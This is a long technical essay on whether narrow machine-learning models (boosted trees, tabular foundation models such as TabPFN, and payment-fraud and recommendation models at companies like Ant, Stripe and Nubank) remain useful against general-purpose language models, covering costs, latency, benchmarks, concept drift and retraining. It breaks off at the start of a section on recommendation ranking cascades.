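Routing sends only the hard cases to a more capable model. At 100 million calls a day, using a narrow model and passing 2% of calls to Sol would cost about $2 million a year, compared with $77 million for sending every call to Sol. But routing doesn't help much with tail latency. If 2% of requests take more than a second, the P99 latency also exceeds a second, even though the average hardly changes. Routing therefore suits work where hard cases can wait, such as reviewing suspicious insurance claims.

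### Limits that cheaper computing does not remove

Calling a model in a distant data center adds network delay, however fast the model is. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers a second, so a server 5,000 kilometers away adds at least 50 milliseconds to every call. That would use up all the time the recommender allows for its model. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* describes a Fast mode that runs Sol up to 2.5 times faster, but this doesn't reduce the network delay. A company can avoid the delay by running an open-weight model on its own servers, though it then needs enough traffic to fill the batches.

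Running a model on a phone or other small device avoids the network, but these devices have little power and slow memory. Ma and Patterson list a typical low-power memory module at 51 gigabytes a second and 3 watts, compared with 1,638 gigabytes a second and 40 watts for one stack of the latest data center memory. With one such low-power module, a model with 8 billion one-byte parameters would take about 160 milliseconds per token. Batching doesn't help because the device has only one user.

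Some machines also have hard real-time deadlines, where a late answer counts as a failure. A motor controller that updates 1,000 times a second has one millisecond per decision. Even if it met that deadline at P99, it could still miss ten times a second, so its designers need a guarantee for the worst case. A small model with a fixed number of steps makes that guarantee much easier to give.

### Will falling prices remove the barrier?

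Falling prices strongly support this view. OpenAI charged $1 per million input tokens for GPT-5.6 Luna in June 2026, cut that to $0.20 in July and released GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 in September (Woolf, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*). *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of five to ten each year between April 2024 and November 2025. At that pace, in six to nine years the feed's 20-million-accelerator option would cost what ten accelerators cost now.

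Prices may not keep falling that fast for the simple models that would do most scoring. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell by a factor of only 1.7 a year for the lowest-scoring group on a test of difficult science questions. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, estimates that prices in the economy tier halve every 1.10 years, a similar rate. At these rates, the wait would be more than 20 years. Luna's price fell much faster in 2026, so neither rate is a safe forecast. Some prices also rise. *OpenRouter in November 2026* (overfeed.news, 2026) counted 129 cuts and 123 rises that month on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models.

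Narrow models can get cheaper to run too. Taboola, a company that recommends articles and ads on other websites, reorganized its ranker's calculations to avoid repeated work. *Context Features Are Cheap* (2026) reports that, on ordinary processors, each server unit then handled 87.5% more requests and P99 latency fell by a third.

This reply is weaker than it sounds. By the break-even formula, if *p* and *c* both fall tenfold while *F* stays the same, the break-even volume rises from 8.2 million calls a day to 82 million. The service with 100 million calls a day, which now saves about $3.4 million a year by using a narrow model instead of Luna, would then save only $65,000. Cheaper serving alone therefore does not make narrow models save money at modest traffic. They would need lower building and maintenance costs, or many more calls.

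The other reply, that volumes grow, is stronger for the largest systems. Woolf cites data from the cloud company Vercel showing that the cost per token fell to 43.3% of its April 2026 level by October while total spending rose. Companies with narrow systems are similarly using cheaper computing to run bigger rankers. *TokenMixer-Large* (2026) reports models of 7 billion parameters for ads and 4 billion for e-commerce in Douyin's live traffic. If a general-purpose model became affordable for such a feed, it would have to outperform a narrow model that had been enlarged on the same budget.

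## Prediction from business tables

If the hypothetical retailer can use a language model to score every payment for less than $2,000 a year, its best reason to keep a separate fraud model is accuracy. The fraud model learns from a table in which each row is a past payment. Most columns hold facts such as the amount and the age of the account, and one column, the label, records whether the payment was fraudulent. The model then predicts the label of a new row. Loan defaults, lost customers, insurance claims and house prices can be predicted the same way. For many years the usual tool has been gradient-boosted trees, and the strongest alternative today is another kind of model that handles only tables.

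### How gradient boosting works

A decision tree sorts rows by yes-or-no questions, such as whether the amount exceeds $500, and makes the same prediction for all rows that end up together. One small tree predicts badly. Gradient boosting, which the statistician Jerome Friedman published in 2001, adds up many small trees and fits each new one to the errors that the earlier ones left:

Fₘ(x) = Fₘ₋₁(x) + η·hₘ(x)

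Here x is a row, Fₘ₋₁(x) is the prediction before the new tree, and hₘ(x) is the new tree's estimate of the remaining error. The learning rate η, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks each correction so that no single tree has too much influence.

Suppose the retailer wants to predict how much four customers will spend next month. It knows how often each visited last month and whether they belong to its loyalty scheme.

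| Customer | Visits | Member | Actual spending | Starting prediction | After tree 1 | After tree 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | no | $8 | $40 | $30 | $24 |
| B | 2 | yes | $32 | $40 | $30 | $36 |
| C | 9 | no | $48 | $40 | $50 | $44 |
| D | 9 | yes | $72 | $40 | $50 | $56 |

The model starts by predicting the average, $40, for everyone. The errors (actual minus predicted) are −32, −8, +8 and +32. The first tree is limited to one split. Splitting the customers by visits gives two groups with average errors of −20 and +20, while splitting them by membership gives −12 and +12. The split by visits explains more of the error, so the tree uses it. With η at 0.5, the model adds half of each group's average error to the prediction, which moves the predictions to $30 and $50.

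The errors are now −22, +2, −2 and +22. Splitting by visits again would give average errors of −10 and +10, but splitting by membership still gives −12 and +12. The second tree therefore splits by membership and moves each prediction by $6. The sum of the squared errors falls from 2,176 to 976 after the first tree and to 544 after the second.

A production model repeats this step hundreds of times with somewhat deeper trees. Engineers stop adding trees when the error on rows outside the training data no longer falls, because more trees would mostly fit noise. For a yes-or-no label such as fraud, each tree fits the negative gradient of a loss function, which is the direction each prediction should move to reduce the loss. When the loss is squared error, that direction is the remaining error.

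### Why trees suit tables

A business table may put a price in dollars beside a country code and a date. A tree splits on one column at a time, so the columns don't need a common scale. A single split can also capture a sharp threshold, such as a jump in customer behavior once an order qualifies for free delivery at $50. A neural network tends to learn smooth functions and may need many examples near $50 to capture the same jump. Each split in a tree uses whichever column reduces the error most, so useless columns are mostly left out and do little harm.

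Studies disagreed on whether trees beat deep learning on tables, though by the early 2020s many practitioners took it for granted that they did. *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) lists three comparisons from 2022 that favored trees and four from 2021 to 2024 that favored neural networks. Some of these studies were tiny, with as few as five data sets. In random samples of fewer than 50 data sets from *OmniTabBench*'s own collection of 3,030, the ranking of the models varied widely, so the earlier studies could easily have disagreed by chance.

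### Giving the table to a language model

The simplest way to use a general-purpose model for this work is to give it each row as text and ask for a prediction. Ding (2026), in *Is It Still Worth Training a Classical Model*, had 126 graduate students try this with two small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 nano and mini, on 18 tables covering problems such as loan default, customer churn and house prices. Ding then estimated how many labeled rows a conventional model needs to outperform the language model.

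The error of a conventional model usually falls along a curve as the number of training rows, N, grows:

error(N) = a·N⁻ᵇ + c

The constant c is the error that would remain even with unlimited data. The language model does not train on the table, so its error, e, stays the same, and the two are equal at

N* = (a ÷ (e − c))^(1/b)

For example, if a = 1, b = 0.5, c = 0.15 and e = 0.25, the conventional model catches up after 100 rows. If a better language model cut e to 0.20, the conventional model would need 400 rows. With enough data, the conventional model catches up unless e is no higher than c.

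In Ding's tests, the conventional model trained on the labels already available beat the language model in 86% of the combinations of table and method, even when Ding scored the language model on its best prompt, chosen in hindsight. When the conventional model overtook the language model within the available data, it typically needed about 6% of the training rows. Boosted trees failed to catch up on only one table, which was synthetic. Five worked examples in the prompt helped the language models, but adding more brought almost no further gain.

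Nano and mini were cheap models even in 2025, so their failure shows little about the best ones. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) tested a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, by putting all the training and test rows into one prompt without letting it run code. It did worse than simple conventional methods on 11 small data sets. Garnelo and Czarnecki had started with 19 but dropped several, partly because the model had memorized some famous ones. In the iris data, for example, it could still correctly classify flowers of one class after they removed every training row for that class.

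Garnelo and Czarnecki then traced the cause to the number of columns. They mixed each table's columns at random into a smaller or larger number of new ones, which roughly preserves the information. As the number grew, eight conventional methods held steady or improved, but the language model got worse. With about 16 columns or more, it usually did no better than always guessing the most common class. Shortening the numbers did not help, and neither did asking for fewer predictions at a time. The model could also read the table, since it found and copied the right answer when they hid it in one of up to 60 columns. Newer language models may do better, and the mixing strips the columns of their meaning, which removes a language model's main advantage. Garnelo works for Fundamental Technologies, which develops tabular models.

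That advantage is knowledge of the world. *From Prompts to Trees* (2026) found that language models were substantially less accurate without column names and a task description. *PHBench* (2026) gave language models only anonymized numbers about startups and found boosted trees far better at predicting which would raise funding. Ding found that hiding names had weaker and less consistent effects, but that replacing exact values with ranges caused a large loss of accuracy, though a conventional model trained on the same ranges kept its accuracy.

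Understanding column names such as "account age" helps a language model most when a company has few labeled examples. But many companies collect labels in the normal course of business, as they learn which loans default or which customers leave. A retailer with 50,000 orders a day would probably soon have enough labels for a model trained on them to outperform the language model. A language model that can run code could do better by training boosted trees on the table, but the trees would then make the predictions.

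### Models pretrained on tables

A tabular foundation model also reads examples as context, but its training consists entirely of predicting missing labels in tables. Neuralk-AI's *Seldon TFM family* (2026), a technical report from a company that sells such models, describes the method that most of them share:

1. A program invents a random network of causes and effects, in which each variable depends on others through a random function with some noise.
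2. It generates rows from this network and picks some variables as columns and one as the label.
3. The model sees some rows with labels and others without, predicts the missing labels, and adjusts its parameters to reduce its errors.
4. After training on a huge number of invented tables, the parameters stay fixed. A company supplies its own labeled rows together with the new ones, and the model predicts all the missing labels in one pass.

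In theory, the best possible prediction for a new row x, given the labeled rows D, is

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, φ) p(φ | D) dφ

where φ is a process that could have produced the table. The formula averages the predictions of all such processes and gives more weight to those that are more plausible in light of D. Nobody can compute this average exactly for a realistic range of processes, so the network learns to approximate it. It therefore works well on a real table only to the extent that the table resembles the invented ones.

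The best-known series is TabPFN, now developed by the company Prior Labs. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) and Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) trace its growth.

| Version | Release | Training rows | Columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v1 | 2023 | 1,000 | 100 |
| TabPFN v2 | 2025 | 10,000 | 500 |
| TabPFN-2.5 | 2025 | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| TabPFN-3 | May 2026 | 1,000,000 | 200 at full length, 2,000 with 100,000 rows |
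| TabPFN-3.5 | September 2026 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 |

The main obstacle was that the model compares rows with one another, so computation grows with the square of the number of rows. Version 2 repeated these comparisons for each group of columns. TabPFN-3 first compresses each row into a single embedding, so the computation needed to compare rows no longer depends on the number of columns. TabPFN-3.5 has 220 million parameters, far fewer than a large language model.

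Such a model takes much less time to prepare than boosted trees but more time to make predictions. In Prior Labs' measurements, tuning and training CatBoost, a common version of boosted trees, took a median of 1,346 seconds per 1,000 training rows, while TabPFN-3.5 took 1.83 seconds. CatBoost then predicted 1,000 new rows in 0.04 seconds, compared with 0.44 seconds for TabPFN-3.5, on a machine with a graphics processor. For live requests, TabPFN can process the training rows once and store the results. According to Prior Labs, the stored data for a million rows takes up about 7 gigabytes for each of the several passes that the model averages. Scoring a new row then takes less than a second, which suits a loan application better than a feed that must respond within 50 milliseconds.

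### Random, temporal and grouped splits

To estimate how well these models will work, engineers withhold some labeled rows from training and test the model on them. A random split picks the withheld rows by chance. A temporal split uses earlier rows for training and later ones for testing. A grouped split keeps all rows from one customer, hospital or country on the same side, so the test uses only groups that were absent from training.

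The right way to split data into training and test sets depends on how the model will be used. *Beyond IID* (2026) gives the example of two analysts with the same payment data. One looks for undetected fraud among past payments, so a random split is a fair test. The other wants to block fraud as it happens and needs a temporal split, because a random split would train the model on payments made after some of those it is tested on.

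Most production systems, like the second analyst's, train on the past and predict the future, often for customers or shops that were not in the training data. A random split can put one payment from a stolen card in the training data and another in the test data, so a model that merely recognizes the card will score better than it would on new cards. When *Beyond IID* used random splits on two data sets that called for grouped ones, the ranking of the models changed considerably. The rank correlation between the random-split and grouped-split rankings was 0.49 for one data set and 0.60 for the other, where 1 would mean an identical order.

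### What the benchmarks found

TabArena, a public leaderboard, compares models on 51 data sets with random splits and up to 100,000 training rows. It uses Elo ratings, which depend on how often each model beats the others. In September 2026, Prior Labs reported a rating of 1866 for TabPFN-3.5 and 1404 for the best tuned trees. By the usual Elo formula, TabPFN-3.5 should beat the trees about 93% of the time. Only a proprietary variant of the same model, rated 1910, ranked higher. Wins can be narrow, though. On average, switching to the best model for each data set would cut the error of TabPFN-3.5 by 7% and that of the trees by 16%.

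More competitors have since tried to take the lead. Neuralk-AI ranked its own Seldon model fourth of 109 entries on November 16. The ten best entries took from under 0.1 to over 8 seconds to make predictions for 1,000 rows.

In June 2026, *Beyond IID* introduced BeyondArena, a benchmark that is closer to what companies face. Its 142 data sets, selected from 1,128 candidates, include many that require temporal or grouped splits and some with up to a million training rows. The paper compared three untuned tabular foundation models with eight conventional models, each tuned by trying 25 random settings.

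The new models won clearly on half of the data sets, and at least one of them matched the best conventional model on another 20%. They did best on small tables and random splits, while trees and conventional neural networks led on grouped and large tables. When the analysis controlled for overlaps between these traits, only large size and grouped splits significantly hurt the new models. They had also appeared weak on temporal splits, but 57% of the temporal data sets had more than 100,000 training rows, compared with 8% of the others. Several of the benchmark's authors work for Prior Labs or helped build the new models, which makes these unfavorable results more credible.

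TabPFN-3.5 narrowed the gap after Prior Labs added more realistic grouped tables to its synthetic training data. It ranked first overall on BeyondArena, though tuned neural networks still led on grouped, temporal and large tables. TabPFN-3.5 matched those networks on grouped and temporal tables with up to 100,000 rows.

The draw on grouped tables depends partly on a change Prior Labs made to the test. For some grouped tasks, BeyondArena removes the column that identifies the group, such as the hospital. Prior Labs restored that column for its own models, which moved TabPFN-3.5 from sixth to first on grouped tables of up to 100,000 rows. It argues that conventional models already benefit from the groups during tuning, and that a company would normally have the column. This is reasonable, but when Prior Labs checked whether the column also helped conventional models, it tested only their default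 versions, not the tuned ones that TabPFN-3.5 had to match.

Jiang and colleagues, who work at Huawei Cloud and Peking University and did not develop TabPFN, found much closer results. On the 1,815 data sets small enough for TabPFN v2, it performed best on 34.5%, neural networks on 33.9% and trees on 31.6%. TabPFN had the best average rank, but counting wins put it at a disadvantage because the other two families could each use the best result from several models. The study is also a weak guide to current performance in production, since it used random splits, default settings and a version of TabPFN from early 2025.

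For now, a company has to try different kinds of model on its own data to find out which suits its table. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, trees tended to win when columns were lopsided, as incomes are, with a few very high values. They attribute this to trees using only the order of the values, but they had already evened out the numerical columns for every model, so this can't be the whole explanation. *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (Herre, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026) tested hundreds of properties of the TabArena data sets and found none that reliably predicted whether foundation models would beat conventional ones, or neural networks beat trees, on a table left out of the analysis. With only 51 data sets, the study may have missed real patterns.

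### Predicting loan defaults

Credit risk is a good test because small differences in accuracy are worth money and tree-based models have long been hard to beat. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 data sets of loan defaults. The measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model gives a random defaulter a higher risk score than a random borrower who repaid. TabPFN-3 averaged 0.764 and CatBoost, the best conventional method, averaged 0.750. Out of every 1,000 pairs of one defaulter and one borrower who repaid, TabPFN-3 ranked about 14 more correctly than CatBoost did.

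The advantage was largest when data were scarce. With 750 loans, TabPFN-3 scored 0.700 and CatBoost 0.677, but with 30,000 the gap narrowed to 0.763 against 0.754. It widened again when Baesens and colleagues removed defaults until only one loan in 400 was a default, with TabPFN-3 scoring 0.718 and CatBoost 0.683. This makes the new models attractive for a bank with a new product or very few defaults. On a second task, predicting how much of a defaulted loan the bank would lose, the best foundation model explained 54% of the variation and CatBoost 49%.

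Two features of the design may have favored TabPFN-3. Baesens and colleagues split the data randomly instead of testing on later loans, so the results don't show how the models would perform in a recession. They also compressed the widest tables into at most 99 combined columns for every method, which can blur the thresholds that tree-based models use.

TabPFN-3 also underestimated the average default rate on all 14 data sets, by a mean of 1.42 percentage points, an error that AUC does not measure. In a portfolio of 10,000 loans, that would mean 142 more defaults than predicted. CatBoost overestimated the rate by 1.27 points on average, while logistic regression, a much older method, was almost exactly right. A lender can ignore the bias if it only needs to rank applicants, but would have to correct it when deciding how much money to set aside for losses.

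### One model for many tables

If tabular foundation models displace boosted trees, companies will consolidate many separately trained models into one. A retailer that used TabPFN for fraud, churn and demand would keep one set of parameters and supply a different table for each job. TabPFN is a domain foundation model whose domain is a data format, the table. It can work with a bank's loans or a hospital's patients, but it only predicts missing values and can't write to an applicant to explain why the bank refused a loan. A company could also train boosted trees to imitate TabPFN and still use the trees to answer live requests.

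It is unclear how many companies have made either change, because benchmarks measure accuracy rather than adoption. Licensing may slow the shift. The common tree libraries are free to use in production, whereas Prior Labs lets companies test the downloadable version of TabPFN-3.5 but requires a commercial license to use it in production.

Model developers' choices are more informative. Google has some of the strongest general-purpose models, including Gemini, but it still released TabFM, a foundation model for tables alone, in June 2026. This favors the vindication reading.

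Tables also complicate the economic case for the remnant reading, which is that developers will pay once for a general model and adapt it cheaply to each task. Tabular foundation models fit this argument in that they spread one large training cost across thousands of tasks. But the knowledge those tasks share is about how columns relate to labels, and a model can learn it from invented numbers without reading any text.

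## Payment fraud: private data, drift and retraining

The payments that a fraud model scores, unlike the tables in a benchmark, change from month to month, partly because criminals react to the model. A payment company therefore has to keep recording which payments turn out to be fraudulent and retraining its model. It has the data to do this, which developers of general-purpose models lack.

### One card payment

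Suppose a thief uses a stolen card number to buy $180 headphones from an online shop. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer*, describe how Ant International, whose Antom brand handles payments for merchants, scores a card payment:

1. A feature platform computes facts about the payment and retrieves earlier payments by the same user, card and device. The retrieval typically takes 50 to 60 milliseconds.
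2. The platform looks up an embedding of the user, which another model has prepared in advance from the user's connections to other users.
3. The fraud model turns all this into a risk score.
4. A decision system combines the score with the company's rules and its limit on how many payments it may stop, then lets the payment through or intervenes.

The company allows 250 milliseconds for the whole process.

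*Explainability Solution Space* (Mestre, Albert and colleagues, 2026) describes a more traditional system, a boosted-tree model at an unnamed European bank. Its 87 features cover the payment itself, its distance from the cardholder's home region, the device and login method, and "velocity", which compares the number and total value of recent payments with the cardholder's habits. The bank blocks a suspicious payment or sends it to an analyst. Mestre and colleagues call the system representative, so its figures are best treated as an illustration. The model scores 4.2 million payments a day, of which about 3,360 are fraudulent. With its reported recall of 83% (the share of frauds it catches) and precision of 71% (the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent), it would flag about 3,930 payments a day, including about 1,140 legitimate ones, and miss about 570 frauds.

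If the headphones payment goes through, the company learns nothing more until the cardholder notices and disputes it. The bank then reverses the payment, called a chargeback, and the company has a label. *TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, measured this delay for payments made in April and May 2026. Of the fraud reports that had arrived by late October, 66% came within 30 days, 86% within 60 and 94% within 90.

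### Concept drift

Let x stand for the features of a payment that the model receives and y for whether the payment is fraudulent. P(x) describes how common each kind of payment is, and P(y|x) is the probability that a payment with those features is fraudulent. Concept drift is a change in P(y|x).

A change in P(x) alone does less harm. Shops receive more large orders in December, for example, but if each large order is as risky as before, the model's scores remain correct. The model may still do worse on kinds of payment that were rare in its training data, and a fixed threshold may flag too many payments. But if criminals discover that small orders from old accounts get through, those orders become riskier and the model's scores for them are too low.

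The two changes also differ in how soon a company can see them. Inputs arrive with the payment, so a company can compare them with the training data at once. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti et al., 2025) describes such monitoring at the digital bank Nubank, which tracks every input field and customers' overall spending. Detecting a change in P(y|x) requires outcomes, which come later.

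A hypothetical platform handles 100,000 payments a month, of which 200 are fraudulent, and can intervene in at most 1,000. Most of the fraud is among 1,000 large orders from new devices and 1,000 small orders from old accounts. The other 98,000 payments include 30 frauds. At first, the model uses all its interventions on the large orders. A frozen model continues to do so, while a retrained one targets whichever kind of order had more fraud two months earlier, the latest month with known outcomes.

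| Month | Frauds in large orders | Frauds in small orders | Recall of frozen model | Recall of retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 10 | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 130 | 40 | 65% | 65% |
| 2 | 100 | 70 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 70 | 100 | 35% | 35% |
| 4 | 40 | 130 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 10 | 160 | 5% | 80% |

The probability of fraud in a large order falls from 16% to 1%, but the number of orders of each kind never changes, so monitoring the inputs would not reveal the problem. Retraining does not correct the model until month 5, because outcomes take two months to arrive. If they had taken one month, the model would have switched in month 4 and caught 65% of the fraud.

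Real models spread their interventions across many kinds of payment, so the decline is usually smaller. *SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026) replayed nine weeks of past payments from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. When each model blocked 5% of payments, monthly retraining raised the recall of CatBoost, a boosted-tree model, by 4.1 percentage points over a frozen version.

### The retraining loop

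To retrain, a company stores each payment's inputs, waits for outcomes, trains a new version, tests it on later payments and puts it into service. The stored inputs must be exactly those available at the time of the decision. In its checks, Nubank found that early repayments of "buy now, pay later" purchases had changed the timestamps of old transactions, which leaked information about the future into the training data.

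The company also has to choose how long to wait before training on a payment. If Ant waited 30 days, it would treat about a third of the frauds as legitimate. Waiting 90 days would give nearly complete labels, but the newest training examples would be three months old.

Blocked payments make this harder because they can't produce chargebacks. The example above assumes the platform learns about all fraud, but a real company never finds out how many of the large orders it blocked were legitimate. It can let some risky payments through and accept the losses, or estimate the number from similar payments it allowed. Tan and colleagues estimated it from payments that scored just below the blocking threshold.

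Fraudsters can change tactics much faster than a monthly retraining cycle can respond. *TRIDENT-Seq*, by Han and colleagues, describes a case in which someone whose payment had failed tried a new card on the same device, then changed both the card and the device. The third attempt succeeded 120 seconds after the first. Other fraudsters work more slowly, building up a record of ordinary purchases before misusing an account. A model can't be retrained within two minutes, but one that takes recent history as input can detect the change of card without retraining. Good inputs therefore reduce the need for retraining, though a new tactic may still leave traces that the model hasn't learned to treat as suspicious.

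### The private-data argument

A fraud model needs the inputs available when a customer pays and the outcomes that arrive later, and the owner of the payment stream has both. A general-purpose model's training data may include a great deal about card fraud, but it does not include the fact that a particular device used four cards that morning, or which of those payments ended in chargebacks.

*TREASURE* (Yeh, Saini and colleagues, 2025) describes a payment model trained at Visa on about six billion transactions from 30 million cardholders, a small sample from a network that processes over 300 billion a year. *CADENCE* (Wu and Huang, 2026) reports that the financial company Revolut trained its PRAGMA model on 24 billion events involving 26 million users. Stripe, which processes payments for other businesses, used tens of billions of transactions. According to Tan and colleagues, the public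 fraud data sets available to outsiders are usually synthetic or so heavily anonymized that they lose the customer histories and label delays that matter in practice.

Even a company that already has a lot of private data can benefit from more. *Expanding Stripe Radar to protect more of your business* describes custom models that combine Stripe's network data with signals from an individual merchant, such as a customer's loyalty status. For early adopters, these models detected at least 15% more fraud with no increase in false alarms.

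### Giving a language model the same data

The owner could still share its data with a general-purpose model, in the prompt or by fine-tuning, even if the model's developer had not seen any payments beforehand.

Tan and colleagues tried this on 16,140 Coinbase payments, including 813 frauds. Their system, SR-Fraud, shows a language model the current payment and up to 15 earlier ones and asks for a risk level from 1 to 5. It blocks payments at level 4 or above. Once a week, a language model reviews past mistakes and proposes rules for borderline cases. An ordinary program then accepts only the rules that the known outcomes support.

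Adding the customer's history improved recall the most. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 saw only the current payment, its recall was 21.6 points lower than the frozen CatBoost model's. With the history, its recall was 5 points higher than CatBoost's, and adding the rules increased the lead to 12.3 points. But the full system also blocked more payments. When Tan and colleagues made every system block exactly 982 payments, SR-Fraud's recall was 3.7 points higher than that of the monthly retrained CatBoost model. The 95% confidence interval for that difference was −2.8 to 10.4 points, so SR-Fraud had no clear advantage over a properly maintained tree model.

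SR-Fraud did much better during a sudden attack in week 8, which accounted for 206 of the frauds. At the same number of blocks, its recall on the attack was 34.5 points higher than the frozen CatBoost's. Retraining CatBoost gained only 10.2 points because the latest training data came from before the attack. The language model could detect that the payments were out of character for the customers without training on labeled examples of the attack. General-purpose models may therefore be useful before labels arrive, although this was only one attack at one company.

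SR-Fraud took an average of 1.45 seconds per payment, and Tan and colleagues propose it as a second check on difficult cases that a tree model has already screened. Newer language models did not improve the results. Without the rules, Claude Sonnet 5 had lower precision and recall than Sonnet 4.6, and Opus 5 did worse than Opus 4.5. The prompt may have suited the older models better, but the result is a reason not to assume that general progress in language models will carry over to fraud detection.

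Tan and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight language model with 9 billion parameters, on about 4,000 examples. It performed about as well as SR-Fraud, and 90% of its answers took no more than 0.94 seconds. The fine-tuned version is still a task-specific model, although it was built from a general-purpose one, and it also needs retraining when fraud changes.

Nubank's experiments on predicting credit default suggest something similar. Braithwaite and colleagues replaced the bank's own transformer with pretrained language models and fine-tuned them on the same task. The AUC for ranking borrowers fell by 0.41% and 0.43% with two Qwen3 models, and by 0.91% with the much older GPT-2.

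Most of the gap for Qwen3 probably comes from how the models represent payments. Nubank's compact format fitted 81 transactions in the space that held only 24 as text for Qwen3. When Nubank's model was limited to 28 transactions, its AUC fell by 0.36%, almost as much as the gap for Qwen3. A language model with room for more transactions might catch up, but it would take more compute, and the two Qwen3 models already took 3.7 and 9 times as long to train as Nubank's.

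### Ant International's live test

The best evidence on what displaces boosted trees comes from an online A/B test at Ant. From June 8 to October 14, 2026, the company randomly assigned 30% of its platform's transactions, about 28 million, to three systems: XGBoost, refitted periodically; a neural network for tables in the style of SAINT, a published model; and a payment foundation model that combines payment histories, tabular features and connections between users.

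Each system could intervene in only 0.5% of payments, so none could win by blocking more. In the first stage, until August 2, the systems scored card payments without stopping any, so the company could see the outcome of every payment. From August 3, they made real decisions.

| Measure | XGBoost | SAINT-style network | Payment foundation model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky payments among the top 0.5% of scores, first stage | 7.39% | 16.52% | 29.79% |
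| Chargeback rate compared with XGBoost, second stage | – | −12.66% | −28.28% |
| Overall loss rate compared with XGBoost, all businesses in the test | – | −18.18% | −37.88% |

If 1,000 of a million payments were risky and each system could stop 5,000 payments, XGBoost would catch 74 of the risky ones at the first-stage rates, and the foundation model would catch 298. Even the best system would miss about 70% of the risky payments.

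The second-stage figure, a 28.28% reduction, is the most informative about savings because it comes from real decisions on one type of business and has a published 95% confidence interval (10.69% to 42.38%). The larger reduction in overall losses pools several businesses and has no such interval. Some chargebacks from the last weeks had not arrived when Ant stopped counting on October 25, but this affected all three systems.

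The new model was fast enough for live use. Its calculations took 47 milliseconds on average and 80 milliseconds at the 99th percentile. The limit was 120 milliseconds for that step and 250 milliseconds for the whole decision.

The model's size is less certain. Han and colleagues describe a model of about 7 billion parameters, of which 1.7 billion are active for any one task. *TRIDENT-Seq* reports the same test with identical results but describes a model of 93 million parameters that takes only payment histories as input. The test therefore can't show how much having billions of parameters improves a model.

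It also compared whole systems, not just algorithms. XGBoost used risk indicators that Ant had developed over several years, while the new model also used the raw histories. XGBoost might have done better with improved summaries of those histories. *TRIDENT-Seq* separates some of the causes of the difference in an offline test on small and medium-sized merchants. XGBoost caught 6.9% of the risk, a neural network trained from scratch on payment histories caught 8.1%, and the same network with pretraining caught 14.3%.

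That pretraining used no fraud labels. The model saw the older 60% of a user's payment history and had to identify the summary of that user's later activity among summaries for similarly active users. Private payment data is therefore useful even before anyone knows which payments were fraudulent. In Ant's wallet business, the pretrained model performed better with 76 fraud examples than a model without pretraining did with all 732. Pretraining helped even when the histories came only from a different Ant business, which gives a company with one large payment stream an advantage when it enters a new market.

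### Models at Stripe, Nubank, Revolut and Visa

Other payment companies have built similar models, but the evidence for them ranges from live use to tests on stored data.

| Model | Task | Reported result | Status when reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe's Payments Foundation Model | Card testing | Detection rate for attacks on large businesses rose from 59% to 97% | In use for card testing, with wider use planned |
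| Nubank's nuFormer | Credit default | AUC 1.25% higher than boosted trees | In use for all customers in one market |
| Revolut's PRAGMA | Six banking tasks | Results on stored data | No live results |
| Visa's TREASURE | Abnormal payments | 111% better than the system in use, on a private measure | Stored data only, with deployment planned |

Card testing means trying many stolen card numbers, often with small payments, to see which still work. Stripe announced its result in 2025 without saying how many legitimate payments the new model stopped, so the jump to 97% is hard to compare with Ant's figures. According to *Stripe's Payments Foundation Model*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, the model treats payments as a separate kind of data and looks at recent activity by the buyer, card, device and merchant. It is not a language model in the familiar sense.

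Nubank's model predicts whether a borrower will be 65 days late on a payment six months later. The bank runs it once a day for over 100 million customers, so response time matters little. Labels take even longer to arrive than for fraud, so Nubank did not run an A/B test of every version. Its main evidence that the model resists drift is that the model's advantage over boosted trees remained stable for six months after the training period. The model did much worse in tests without conventional features such as credit bureau scores.

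Yeh and colleagues also tested how much it helps Visa to use one model for many purposes. A version they trained only to detect abnormal payments performed 96% better than the system in use, while the full model performed 111% better. Most of the gain therefore did not depend on combining tasks, though combining them helped.

### What private data protect

These cases suggest that private data protect a company's position in its domain, but don't protect its small models from larger ones trained on the same data. Ant and Nubank used their data to build large neural networks that outperformed their own boosted trees. These networks are domain foundation models, and sharing one across several tasks or businesses is consolidation. No general-purpose model took over the scoring in any of the live systems. The cases therefore support the vindication reading as a claim about narrow models, but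 somewhat weaken its claim that companies will keep many small, separate ones.

Small models are still useful where data are limited. Wu and Huang describe a model with 2.7 million parameters at Slope, a business lender that had only 47 million transactions for training. The model uses a language model's descriptions of past payments to predict when a company's next payment will arrive and how large it will be. In a test on credit applications, replacing the old system's predictions with the model's lowered the loss rate by 13.1% at the same approval rate.

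A company with little data may not keep its own model. The hypothetical retailer with 50,000 orders a day sees only activity in its own shop, while its payment provider may have seen the same card fail at a dozen others. The retailer could send its customer signals to the provider and retire its fraud model. The provider's model, also a narrow one, would then score every payment.

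## Recommendation and ad ranking

A recommender picks a few dozen items from a catalogue of millions, whereas a fraud model scores one payment at a time. Companies have usually split the work of recommendation among many narrow models. Some of the largest companies are now merging those models, using methods from language models.

### The ranking cascade

The most accurate models are too slow to score a whole catalogue while a user waits. Recommenders therefore work in stages that form a ranking cascade, with slower and more accurate models handling fewer items:

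1. Retrieval selects thousands of candidates from the catalogue. Several candidate generators run side by side, each with a fast method such as finding items similar to those the user recently liked.
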